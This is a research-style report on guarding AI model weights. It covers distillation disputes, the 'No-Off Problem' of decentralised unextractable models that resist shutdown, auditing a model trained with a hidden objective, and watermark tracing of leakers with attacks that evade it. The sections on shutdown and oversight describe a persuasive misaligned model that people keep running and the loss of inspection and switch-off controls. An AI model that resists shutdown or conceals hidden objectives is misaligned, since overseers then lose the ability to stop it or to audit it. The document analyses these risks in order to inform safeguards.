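China rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's questions. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US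 AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry had earlier claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. They write for the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party.

In private the Chinese position was a little softer. At talks in Chengdu in July, officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The disagreement matters to anyone guarding a model because it bears on whether answers alone can give away most of the model's value or an imitator also needs a lot of skill of its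 own.

### Why rare data are different

The economic case against secrecy is strong for general language models, whose developers all train on much the same public text, but much weaker for a model that depends on data nobody else has. The OpenFold3 consortium's lead over the best public model came from its members' private structures, and TuneLab's models depend on Lilly's own test results. A competitor can't match such models by waiting four months for the next free release, because no developer of free models has the structures or the test results either.

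Each year, a consortium could check whether its model still beats the best public one by testing both on private examples kept out of training. Once the difference has shrunk to almost nothing, encryption and audits are no longer worth paying for. Some groups may still want to keep control for other reasons. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, praises a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

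Distillation remains a threat to models trained on rare data, but it requires access to the model, and whoever runs the model can count the queries. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which would not stand out among a public service's millions of users. But a consortium has perhaps ten members and knows them all. If it allowed each one 10,000 queries a day, a member would need more than four years to make 16 million.

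A limit like this stops someone from copying a whole model, but not a narrow skill. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, half a day's allowance. Drug companies also have honest reasons to send many queries. A company that screens ten million molecules ends up with ten million predictions, which make an excellent training set for an imitation, and its queries look exactly like normal use. In such cases the group has to rely on a contract that forbids training on the answers.

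The agencies' other advice to American developers is poorly suited to a consortium. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to anyone suspected of distillation, so that they are less useful as training data. A chatbot company can risk this, but a drug consortium that suspected the wrong member would be sending false predictions to a laboratory choosing which compounds to test in animals.

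Keeping the weights private is still worthwhile for such a group, because a member without a copy has to query the model openly, at a rate the group sets.

### The No-Off Problem

The safety objection applies mainly to large general models. Long, who wants to build unextractable models, states it most fully. In the 2024 paper that proposed paying contributors with shares, he named the "No-Off Problem" and called it the most significant long-term risk of his approach.

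If a company's model turns out to be dangerous, a few people can cut the power to its servers. But a model spread over a network keeps running when some machines leave, as long as the rest can hold all its pieces. Long imagines a persuasive model that its trainers have failed to align with human interests or have deliberately made harmful. It doesn't need to be conscious or have goals of its own, because people will keep adding machines to the network if it is persuasive or profitable enough. To stop it, the participants would have to give up their income and leave at about the same time, and newcomers would have to choose not to replace them.

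The number of operators who must leave to stop a model depends on how many copies of each stage exist. Suppose a model has ten stages with ten copies of each, and each operator independently has a 90% chance of switching off. There is about a 99% chance that some stage loses every copy, which stops the model. With 100 copies of each stage, the chance is only about 0.03%. Extra copies also make an unextractable model easier to steal, so a network that limits copies for secrecy would also be easier to stop. But the operators could restart the model if they had all saved their pieces at the same moment.

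As an emergency brake, Long suggests that outsiders who consider a training run dangerous could join it repeatedly and send bad updates until the model is ruined. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the network couldn't check contributions cheaply and reliably. But a network that pays for work needs such checks to prevent fraud, and the better they are, the less effective the brake is. Bad updates also have no effect on a finished model that is only used to answer queries. Long accepts that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option.

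Long nevertheless concludes that open networks would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because participants would cooperate on one model instead of racing one another, smaller countries could own part of it, and everyone would know how it had been trained. He goes too far in claiming that public training recipes would eliminate the danger of hidden harmful behaviour. He warns in the same paper that malicious contributors may change a model's behaviour by sending false updates, which a published list of training data would not reveal.

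### Inspecting a model that nobody holds

By 2026 Pluralis' researchers had worked out how to make a model unextractable. Long and colleagues acknowledged that the method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and content controls. They also acknowledged that it could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

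The paper proposes two remedies. Participants with different interests should jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, and the network should continuously publish measurements that outsiders can check. Neither remedy gives anyone the power to switch the model off. The people enforcing the rules would also earn money from each query, and the paper doesn't say what would happen if most of them preferred to keep the model running.

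The loss of inspection may be less complete than the paper suggests. Researchers often look for a concept inside a model, such as deception, with a probe, a list of numbers $v$ that they multiply by a layer's results $X$ to get a score. The transforms change $X$ into $XT$, but the machine in that stage can change the probe in the same way as its other weights:

$$(XT)(T^{-1}v) = Xv.$$

The score stays the same, so a network could build probes into its stages and publish what they measure. Long and colleagues don't discuss this option, and outsiders would see only the results of checks that the participants had agreed to run.

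Some evidence suggests that access to the weights helps auditors. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the weights and the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams and one model are too few for a firm conclusion, and the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the weights did. An open network could publish its data as well as its weights, which would give its auditors the access the fourth team lacked.

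Outside researchers have written little about the No-Off Problem itself, so most of the arguments on both sides come from Pluralis, which hopes to profit from such networks.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing the weights lets anyone inspect them, but it creates another model that no one can shut down. Meta could not take back LLaMA after a week. Long uses this to argue for his own approach, an unextractable network, in which a single person can't remove the safeguards because changes to the model need the agreement of many participants.

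| | Weights in one company's data centre | Unextractable network | Published or leaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch the model off | The company, or a government that orders it to | Enough participants acting together | Each holder, but only their own copy |
| Who can examine the parameters | The company and anyone it admits | Participants jointly, if they agree to | Anyone |
| Who can remove the safeguards | The company | Participants jointly | Anyone with some skill and a modest amount of computing |

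An unextractable network is harder to stop and inspect than a company's data centre. It may be easier to stop than a model with published weights, because there is only one running model and its machines must constantly exchange data, which internet providers could look for. If a model ever began to spread by itself, published weights would be worse, since the model could run on any large enough machine without needing anyone else to join.

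The time open-weight models take to match closed ones gives some protection against the misuse of published weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. Software companies can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its restrictions. Six months is probably enough for a web browser that updates itself, but not for the control system of a power station. No comparable repair protects people from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

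### Tests that could decide between them

The most useful evidence about unextractable networks would come from a shutdown drill. The operator of a live network, where strangers hold every stage and earn real money, would announce that the model had to stop and measure how long it kept answering. Some participants should be instructed to refuse, and some should be able to earn more by staying. Pluralis' 2026 run doesn't provide this evidence, because Pluralis held both ends of the model and could have stopped it at any moment.

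Larger versions of the hidden-objective experiment could show how much inspecting the weights helps auditors. Researchers would plant faults in a range of models and give some auditors the weights, some only the models' answers, and some the answers and a set of built-in probes. All the auditors should have the training data, so that the comparison isolates the value of the weights. If the auditors with probes found nearly as many faults as those with the weights, losing the ability to inspect the weights would be a weak objection to unextractable models.

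The case against published weights depends on how often people use modified copies to do serious harm that they could not have done with a closed service. Investigators of cyberattacks could record which model the attackers used, whether they had removed its safeguards, and whether a closed provider would have blocked them. Finding few such cases over several years would favour circulation, though only for models no more capable than those already published. One attack with a biological weapon could outweigh that evidence, so for models that might help with such weapons, governments will have to decide before the evidence exists.

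## Does a mark survive what leakers can do to it?

A group with rare data may want to keep its model private, and marking is the cheapest technical way to discourage leaks. But a leaker can modify its copy for as long as it likes before passing the model on. If the leaker can erase the mark without spoiling the model, the group may never find out who leaked it.

### One leaker working alone

Three common changes to a model can damage a mark. Fine-tuning trains the copy further, usually on the leaker's own data. Pruning sets the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero, and quantisation stores every parameter with fewer digits to save memory. Honest users make these changes too, so they may damage a mark without meaning to.

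DUW reads a participant's key from the model's internal features. Yu and colleagues tested it on copies that ten participants held at the end of training. After 50 passes of fine-tuning, the copies still gave the right key for at least 99% of their triggers, and the server traced all ten. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, which Yu and colleagues attributed to the participants' small datasets. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose slightly. Pruning up to half of the parameters did not affect tracing, and random noise erased the marks only when it was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy to chance.

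The fine-tuning was mild, however. The leakers used a step size of 0.00001, a thousandth of the one Xu and colleagues later used against TraMark. The networks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a leaker in a hurry would try larger steps.

In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, the leakers used the model to label a separate collection of photographs and then trained it on those labels. The server still traced every copy, although the CIFAR-10 copies gave the right key for only 66% of their triggers. The leakers were retraining the stolen copy itself, although Yu and colleagues call this model extraction. Distillation normally produces a different network, and DUW's decoder could probably recover little from that network's features.

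TraMark keeps its marks in 1% of the model's parameters and reads them from the model's ordinary answers. Xu and colleagues pruned between 30% and 99% of the parameters in marked copies. Accuracy and tracing both held up until about 70% of the parameters were removed, then fell together. This is a little surprising, because the server had put the marks in the parameters closest to zero, which pruning removes first. Training on the triggers probably makes many of those parameters larger. Xu and colleagues conclude that the marked parameters have become too closely tied to the others for simple pruning to separate them.

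Fine-tuning for 30 passes at the normal step size barely affected TraMark. Steps up to ten times as large reduced tracing only when they also damaged the model. After quantisation to 16 or 8 bits, the server still traced 98.3% of copies, down from 99.2%. Xu and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 2.1 points from quantisation, but the figures in their table average to a loss of only 0.1, so a leaker could quantise a copy with little harm to the model.

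Xu and colleagues also considered a leaker who knows that the model contains a backdoor and uses a published tool for removing backdoors. On pictures of clothing, the share of copies traced correctly fell from 97% to 70%, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, which would make it hard to sell. The result on CIFAR-10 is more worrying because tracing fell from 100% to 90% while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 85.1%. Some leakers would accept that loss of accuracy, and because TraMark always names the closest match, each failure would identify an innocent participant as the leaker. On CIFAR-100, the tool did not affect tracing.

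Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests on language models with EmbTracker, which gives each participant's copy a different secret trigger word. They fine-tuned three marked models on each of four datasets. In almost every case, the leaker's word still produced the fixed response at least about 90% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other participants' words. The mark remained readable after they pruned 30% of the parameters. With more pruning, the model performed worse than it had before the group trained it. When they changed the parameters' numerical precision, the response rate stayed above 95%, even where accuracy dropped noticeably.

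The fine-tuning test favors EmbTracker because it trains only the add-on modules, which leaves EmbTracker's marked word vectors unchanged. A leaker who retrained the whole model could change those vectors too, but this would take much more computing power.

Zhao and colleagues also had a leaker add a second mark by the same method, without knowing the word it had been assigned. The original word still produced the response 98% of the time, and the new one almost always did. The leaker would remain traceable but could claim that the model was its own, so Zhao and colleagues suggest registering dated triggers with a trusted authority.

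These tests make it likely that a traceable mark survives routine handling and a half-hearted attempt by one person to remove it. They are weaker evidence that it would survive a determined thief, because each method's inventors chose the attacks used to test it.

### Versions saved during training

Unlike an outside thief, a participant has earlier versions of the model. In *Black-box Model Watermarking in Federated Learning*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien, Sakhnovych (2024) examined whether these versions help to weaken a mark, using experiments with 20 participants on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

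One class of attack estimates what the marking changed by comparing versions of the model from before and after the server first adds the mark. Another uses saved versions to reconstruct images that resemble the secret triggers, then trains the final model to stop responding to them. Sakhnovych counted a reconstruction attack as successful if the model lost less than five points of accuracy and gave the assigned answer to fewer than 47% of the triggers, the threshold WAFFLE uses to prove ownership. Comparing versions and reconstructing triggers from two versions both worked better than pruning or reconstructing triggers from a single version.

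Sakhnovych also tested a defence in which the server requires a stronger mark as the model becomes more accurate. The defence weakened one form of the reconstruction attack but not another, and it made marking more work for the server. The attacks targeted ownership watermarks, so they are only indirect evidence about traceable ones. But a traceable mark also changes the model at a known stage of training, so there is no obvious reason why it would be safer.

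A leaker may have an unmarked version of the model to compare with the marked one if the group started from a public model or the server began marking late. DUW and TraMark both begin marking after training has started. Yu and colleagues argue that early versions are too inaccurate to be worth protecting. This holds for their CIFAR-100 model, which was 29% accurate when marking began and 57% at the end, but their digit model was already 85% accurate before the first mark and reached only 89%. A participant that saved that early digit model could leak it without having to remove a mark.

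TraMark adds no marks during the first half of training. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 rounds. It was 86.5% accurate after 250 rounds and 87.6% accurate at the end. If a consortium's model improved at a similar pace, participants would have unmarked copies of nearly full quality long before TraMark added its first mark.

### Why averaging two copies works so well

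Participants who collude can merge their copies. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters that two copies have in common, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes that mark each copy. The average of the copies is

$$\frac{(\theta+\delta_1)+(\theta+\delta_2)}{2} = \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_2 .$$

When two differently marked copies of a model are averaged, the part they share, which makes the model useful, keeps its full strength. Each mark drops to half strength and the other mark interferes with it. Federated averaging also relies on copies remaining useful when averaged, so copies of a model trained this way are unusually easy to merge.

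If two leakers average their copies, each copy's mark is halved, and a halved mark often doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose that an unmarked model gives a certain noise image a score of 1.0 for "frog" and 0 for everything else. The server adds 1.5 to "ship" in one copy and 1.5 to "cat" in the other, so the first copy answers "ship" and the second "cat". If the scores average as the parameters do, the merged model gives "ship" and "cat" 0.75 each. It therefore still answers "frog", and the investigator learns nothing. In a deep network the scores don't average neatly, so the merged model's answer may be unpredictable.

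Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues marked 20 participants' copies of an image network with different triggers. Averaging two copies damaged the marks more than any other change they tried, and the merged model remained accurate.

There is little evidence on how well the three methods above withstand this attack. Yu and colleagues tested DUW against four removal attacks, but merging was not one of them. Xu and colleagues suggest giving each TraMark participant a more individual model, so that comparing copies would no longer reveal the marked parameters, but they test neither the attack nor this remedy. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues left TraMark out of their comparison because they consider it inherently vulnerable to collusion.

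Zhao and colleagues assume that no one colludes. Averaging two EmbTracker copies would move each participant's marked word vector halfway back to the ordinary one, which may or may not stop the fixed response.

### Tracing colluders with Tardos codes

The problem is older than federated learning. A company that sends each customer a slightly different copy of a film also has to expect that several customers will mix their copies. Tardos codes, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos, assign the differences so that a mixed copy can still be traced to at least one of the customers who mixed it.

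Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2025), in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, describe how to use these codes on a model that an investigator can only query:

1. The server prepares one set of triggers for everyone.
2. For each trigger, it secretly draws a probability for every possible answer. It then assigns each participant an answer at random, using those probabilities.
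3. It trains each copy to give that participant's answers.
4. The investigator submits the triggers to a suspect model one by one. After each reply, every participant's suspicion score goes up if the reply matches its assigned answer and down if it does not.
5. The investigator accuses a participant whose total passes a threshold, which rises slowly with the number of queries.

Because all participants share the triggers, each query provides evidence about all of them. Unlike TraMark, the method doesn't need as many possible answers as participants, because it identifies each participant by a long sequence of answers. Ten possible answers and 250 triggers allow $10^{250}$ different sequences.

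If the server gave the model's reply a probability of $p$, a participant's score changes by

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ for a match, and by } \ -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ for a miss.}$$

A match on a rare answer is stronger evidence than a match on a common one. A match adds almost 10 points when $p$ is 0.01, but only one when $p$ is 0.5. The formula gives an innocent participant, whose answers are unrelated to the suspect model, an average score of zero. Over $t$ queries, that participant's total will typically differ from zero by about $\sqrt{t}$.

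The threshold after $t$ queries is

$$Z(t) = L\left(\frac{1}{3\sqrt{\tau}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{9\tau}+\frac{2t}{L}}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of a false accusation and $\tau$, the cutoff, is the lowest probability that the server may give any answer. Rare answers can produce large scores by luck, so a lower cutoff requires a higher threshold.

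### An invented example

The following numbers are calculated from the formula for an invented case. Suppose there are ten possible answers and, for simplicity, all are equally likely for every trigger. The cutoff is 0.01, and the acceptable chance of a false accusation is one in a million. A match then adds $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$ points, and a miss subtracts one third of a point.

If a single participant leaks its copy and the mark is intact, every reply matches. After 34 queries that participant has 102 points, above the threshold of about 101, so the investigator can accuse it. An innocent participant would typically score within about six points of zero.

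Suppose that two participants average their copies, that their assigned answers differ on every trigger, and that the merged model gives each one's answer half the time. Each colluder gains an average of $(3 - \tfrac{1}{3})/2 = 1\tfrac{1}{3}$ points per query. After 85 queries, each has about 113 points, just above the threshold. On average, though, the server would assign the two the same answer on one trigger in ten, and about 74 queries would then be enough. Collusion therefore slows tracing but doesn't prevent it.

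All this depends on the marking assumption, that a merged copy can contain only what the colluders' copies contained. The assumption is reasonable for a film spliced from two versions, but a merged neural network can give an answer that belongs to neither colluder, as in the "frog" example. If a share $v$ of the triggers produces such answers, which count as misses for both colluders, each colluder's average gain per query falls to $\tfrac{5}{3}(1-v) - \tfrac{1}{3}$.

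| Triggers that give neither colluder's answer | Average gain per query | Queries needed for an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 85 |
| 30% | 0.83 | About 150 |
| 50% | 0.50 | About 295 |
| 80% | 0 | No number is enough |

With 250 triggers, the server would usually miss both colluders once about 46% of the merged model's replies matched neither of them. When 80% match neither, the model matches each colluder on one trigger in ten, no more often than it matches an innocent participant.

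### Early tests on handwritten digits

In a 2024 paper, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used Tardos codes on a small network for reading digits. They could identify at least one colluder in groups of up to six, even after fine-tuning or pruning. In their 2025 paper, they trained the same kind of network with 100 participants and 1,000 triggers. When the server simply trained each copy on its triggers, the copies soon gave every assigned answer correctly. But the marks relied on a small, weak group of neurons, and merging the copies destroyed them, which made them useless for tracing.

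Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González switched off random parts of the network while embedding the marks (a standard technique called dropout), which spread the marks over more neurons. They also scaled down the less important parameters beforehand, so that the marks would end up in parameters that an attacker could not easily change. These changes generally reduced the number of queries needed to catch colluders, in tests with groups of up to ten.

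Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues later reported that neither improvement, dropout or scaling, had a significant effect on larger networks that classify photographs. In these networks, the merged model's answers to the triggers often bore little relation to those of the copies combined to make it.

### Training copies to survive a merger

BlackCATT, which Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues published in February 2026, addresses the case where leakers merge their copies. The server holds every participant's copy, so it can merge pairs of copies during training and adjust them until the merged model can be traced to at least one of the two participants.

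Let $W_j$ be the triggers with participant $j$'s assigned answers, and let $\ell(W, \theta)$ be the error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on them. To mark participant $j$'s copy, the server picks a few other participants $m$, five in the experiments, and minimises

$$\ell(W_j, \theta_j) + \lambda \sum_m \min\Big(\ell(W_j, \theta_{jm}),\; \ell(W_m, \theta_{jm})\Big), \qquad \theta_{jm} = \frac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}.$$

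The first term trains the copy to give its own answers. The second trains the merged model $\theta_{jm}$ to give either participant's answers. Either will do, so the server uses the smaller of the two errors, which trains the merged model toward the answers it is already closer to giving. The weight on the simulated mergers is $\lambda$, set to 0.1 in the experiments.

BlackCATT also changes the triggers to keep strong marks from making the copies too different. After each round, the server slightly alters the pixels of the trigger images to make the assigned answers easier for the copies to learn, so smaller differences between copies are enough to carry the marks. In the experiments, no pixel could end up more than 64 brightness steps, out of 255, from its original value.

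Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues add functional regularisation for networks with batch normalisation, which are harmed most when copies drift apart. The server runs each copy on some ordinary images and penalises it if its answers differ from the average of all copies' answers. The copies then give similar answers on ordinary images and different ones only on the triggers. The images don't have to resemble the training data. Most of the experiments used 500 paintings, although the task was to recognise animals, vehicles and other everyday things.

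All three parts contribute. Without the changes to the triggers, the marks took much longer to become reliable. Without the simulated mergers, more of the merged model's replies belonged to neither colluder. Without the regularisation, the network with batch normalisation became less accurate at its main task.

### How often colluders escape

In the main experiments, 20 participants trained a model for 1,500 rounds, with ten taking part in each round. The investigator had 250 triggers. For each group size, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues chose 100 random groups of participants, merged the copies within each group, and counted how often the investigator used all the triggers and still could not accuse anyone.

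When two participants merged their final copies, BlackCATT let the investigator catch at least one of them every time, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. There were no escapes in 100 trials, so the true escape rate is probably below 3%. With five colluders, no group escaped on CIFAR-100, but 54% did on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many possible answers, so a match can be much stronger evidence. With ordinary marking, the investigator caught single leakers about as reliably as with BlackCATT but could not find colluders.

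Colluders can also build the merged model from whole layers of different copies instead of averaging the copies. BlackCATT remained mostly effective against this, although the server had simulated only averages. Pruning the merged model and then fine-tuning it on all the colluders' data was a stronger attack. Even then, the investigator would probably catch at least one colluder in groups of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Heavier pruning helped more groups escape but made the model less accurate.

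These limits may be acceptable for a consortium of companies. In a ten-company group, five colluders would be half the members, and each would have to trust the other four to keep quiet for years. They would also have little need to sell the model secretly if they could outvote the other members. Collusion between two members is much more plausible, and BlackCATT handles it well at the end of training. The limits are more serious where one party can enrol under several names, because it can build a large group without having to trust anyone.

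An outsider who runs the stolen model may also notice the investigation. BlackCATT's triggers look like coloured noise, so an online service could refuse to answer them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried making triggers from natural pictures with smaller changes. These would be harder to spot, but they made the model slightly less accurate and gave the investigator less evidence per query. A larger trigger set also helps, because the investigator can save some triggers for a later case.

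### Leaking an early version

Colluders can leak an early version of the model, which may be almost as accurate as the final one and carry weaker marks. BlackCATT also keeps changing its triggers, so the latest ones may no longer match that early version. The server can avoid this by saving the triggers from earlier rounds. The table gives the share of colluding groups that escaped, first with the triggers from the end of training and then with those saved in the round of the leak.

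| Task and round of the leaked copies | Accuracy of that version (%) | Two colluders escape: latest / saved triggers (%) | Five colluders escape: latest / saved triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, round 250 | 68.9 | 72 / 8 | 100 / 82 |
| CIFAR-100, round 500 | 69.4 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 13 |
| CIFAR-100, round 1,000 | 69.7 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1 |
| CIFAR-100, round 1,500 | 70.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, round 250 | 86.5 | 100 / 63 | 100 / 100 |
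| CIFAR-10, round 500 | 87.5 | 20 / 0 | 94 / 50 |
| CIFAR-10, round 1,000 | 87.6 | 0 / 0 | 81 / 55 |
| CIFAR-10, round 1,500 | 87.6 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 |

On CIFAR-100, two colluders who leak the version from round 250 lose 1.3 points of accuracy and escape 72% of the time if the investigator has only the latest triggers. Saved triggers reduce this to 8%. A set of 250 small colour images takes up less than a megabyte, so the server could save a set from every round of training in little more than a gigabyte. The investigator doesn't know which round a suspect model comes from and would have to try several sets. That takes more queries and makes it more likely that someone innocent is incriminated by chance.

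Saved triggers don't solve the problem on CIFAR-10. Two colluders at round 250 lose only 1.1 points and still escape 63% of the time, and five colluders always escape. The model learned its main task faster than it learned the marks.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest freezing the triggers earlier or using more computation on them. On CIFAR-100, adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once reduced escapes at round 250 from 72% to 43%, even with the latest triggers. The server also began catching half of all pairs 130 rounds sooner. The best version of the model was about one point less accurate, roughly the accuracy the colluders would have given up by leaking early.

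Researchers who work on tracing colluders often treat a 50% chance of catching someone as a sufficient deterrent. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues add that colluders don't know the triggers, so they cannot tell whether a particular merged model is still traceable. But colluders can read the published escape rates. The penalty needed to deter a $1 million sale would rise from $5 million at a 50% chance of tracing to about $9 million at a 72% escape rate. Few members of a hospital consortium would sign an agreement with a penalty that large.

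### A test on large language models

BlackCATT's results come from networks that sort small images into 10 or 100 classes, and all participants had similar data. Hospitals and drug companies have very different data, which usually makes copies harder to combine. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that a model that generates text or pictures would need an extra step to turn its output into one of a fixed set of answers. For a chatbot, a set of unusual questions with ten permitted replies each might be enough.

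Merging is a realistic threat to marks in language models, because hobbyists routinely combine published models, as they did with Mistral's leaked one. A convincing test would therefore start from a public language model with at least seven billion parameters. Ten to twenty participants with different kinds of text would train it together, exchanging add-on modules as real groups do. The server would mark every copy from the first round that produces a useful model.

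An independent team would then play the leakers. It should know the marking method but not the server's secrets, and have the participants' data and every version of the model they received. In separate trials, it would hold the copies of one, two, three and five participants, and it could merge, fine-tune, prune, quantise or distil them. It could also leak only the add-on modules, which would not carry EmbTracker's mark. The investigators would see only the suspect models' answers, and some of those models should have no connection with the group.

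The test should measure how much of the group's work the leakers keep. Suppose the public model answers 60% of a set of specialist questions correctly and the joint model answers 75%. A stolen copy that scores 74% retains almost all of the improvement, while one that scores 62% is worth little more than the free original. The test should include at least 100 trials for each number of colluders, because a small sample might contain no escapes even if they are not rare.

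If two colluders usually lost most of those 15 points before they became untraceable, a consortium that trains language models could rely on marking. If they could avoid being traced with a model that still scored 74%, or by leaking a version from halfway through training, marks would protect only against lone leakers, and the consortium would have to keep the parameters away from any members it suspected might work together.

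## Can an accusation of leaking be believed?

Suppose ten hospitals find a suspicious model on sale and their tracing test points to hospital 3. Before the other nine demand damages, they need to know how often the test points to an innocent hospital, and whether anyone else could have leaked hospital 3's copy.

### How often tracing accuses the innocent

With FedTracker and TraMark, the investigator names the participant whose mark best matches the suspect model, but a model from outside the group will also have a best match. Any photograph classifier will put one of TraMark's ten handwritten digits in its assigned class more often than it does the other nine. The investigator therefore needs a minimum score below which they accuse nobody, and must test it on models unconnected with the group. Xu and colleagues define such a threshold for deciding whether a model belongs to the group, and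 a careful investigator would apply it before naming anyone.

Small error rates matter because most suspect models will not be leaked copies. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, ten of which are leaked copies. The test correctly identifies the leaker for 90% of the leaked copies, but wrongly identifies someone as a leaker for 1% of the unrelated models. The investigator would then make nine correct accusations and about ten false ones.

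BlackCATT's Tardos scoring lets the investigator choose the acceptable chance of a false accusation. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set this limit at one in a million and saw no false accusations, but nobody can confirm such a low rate without testing millions of models. They therefore relaxed the limit to one in ten and counted the errors. On CIFAR-100, a match on the rarest possible answer adds about 32 points to a participant's score. By the formula for the threshold, two such lucky matches early in the test are enough for an accusation under the relaxed limit, while the strict limit requires at least ten.

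They then used the triggers of a 60-participant group to query 250 unmarked models that they had trained separately. The test accused someone for 21 of these models (8.4%), close to the permitted 10%. When one or two participants had leaked the model, the test never accused an innocent participant. With five colluders, it accused an innocent participant in 1% of trials in groups of 20 and 60, and in 4.2% in groups of 40.

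The theory therefore predicted the error rate well at one in ten. This makes a rate of one in a million more credible but doesn't establish it, because the theory assumes that the triggers are unrelated to their assigned answers. BlackCATT breaks this assumption when it adjusts the triggers to make the answers easier to learn.

In some tests of BlackCATT, false accusations kept falling on the same participants when the server made the probabilities of the possible answers almost equal. Almost equal probabilities had helped to catch colluders in earlier work. But when colluders heavily pruned a merged model and trained it again, the marks mostly disappeared and the model went back to the answers it would give without them, such as "frog" for most noise images. A participant whose assigned answers happened to include many frogs then looked guilty. More queries would make this error worse, because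 every further "frog" adds to the same innocent participant's score. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues avoided the problem by using uneven probabilities.

Their unrelated models were also easier to clear than some real suspects' models would be. A hospital may have trained its own model on the records it contributed to the consortium, or a company may have started from the same public model as the consortium. An investigator should test the accusation rule on models like these too.

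### When the accuser holds the same copy

In all the tracing methods that identify a leaker, the server prepares every marked copy. If one of the server's employees sells hospital 3's copy, the test will correctly identify the copy as hospital 3's, and everyone will wrongly conclude that hospital 3 leaked it. If hospital 3 is guilty, it can blame the server for the same reason. Xu and colleagues assume that the server is always reliable, and also have it carry out the verification. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also assume a fully trusted server, but they call this assumption restrictive and note that the server could have reasons to collude with a dishonest participant.

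Another participant may also be able to frame hospital 3 if it can guess hospital 3's triggers. In most of TraMark's experiments, participant 3's copy learns to put handwritten 3s in class 3. A leaker who knows this could train its own copy to do the same and try to weaken its own mark. Xu and colleagues intend the server to keep the marking secret, but a group that uses the published code should at least choose different images and assign the answers at random.

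Sellers of digital films and pictures faced the problem of framing in the 1990s. In ordinary fingerprinting, both the seller and the buyer have the marked copy, so a leaked copy proves nothing about which of them leaked it. Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed asymmetric fingerprinting in 1996, in which only the buyer ever sees the marked copy. Nasir Memon and Ping Wah Wong published a practical version, the buyer-seller watermarking protocol, in 2001:

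1. A trusted authority creates a random mark for the buyer, encrypts it so that only the buyer can read it, and signs it.
2. The seller puts a mark of its own into the picture, to recognise the sale later. It then shuffles the buyer's encrypted mark into a secret order and adds it to the picture using homomorphic encryption.
3. The buyer decrypts the result and gets a picture that the seller has never seen.
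4. If a copy turns up, the seller uses its own mark to look up the sale. It gives a judge the buyer's encrypted mark and the secret order. The judge has the buyer decrypt the mark and checks whether it is in the copy.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 50 and the buyer's mark changes it by +1. The seller adds the encrypted values, $[50] + [1] = [51]$, without knowing whether the mark was +1 or −1. The seller can't produce the buyer's copy, so a copy with the full mark must have come from the buyer.

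FedTracker, DUW, TraMark and BlackCATT lack this protection, and EmbTracker has only a small part of it. In EmbTracker, each participant's secret word comes from that participant's digital signature. The server can't forge that signature, so it can't assign a word to someone after the fact. But the server still has the marked copy and could leak it.

The buyer-seller protocol would be easiest to adapt for marks that an investigator reads from the parameters, because the server can add those without training. The server would keep an unmarked global model and add each participant's encrypted mark before sending out a copy. Participants would return only the change from the copy they received, since a full trained copy would reveal their mark to the server. The server would also have to encrypt many parameters that carry no mark, or participants would know which ones do. If the server then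 leaked its own version, that version would contain no participant's mark. Marks read from a model's answers would be much harder to adapt, because the server would have to train on the triggers under encryption.

Until such a scheme exists, a group can reduce the risk by having an outside company run the server, deleting each marked copy once its recipient has it, and logging all access to copies not yet deleted. The logs would matter in a dispute because a mark alone can only narrow the source of the leak to hospital 3 or the server.

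### Forged claims of ownership

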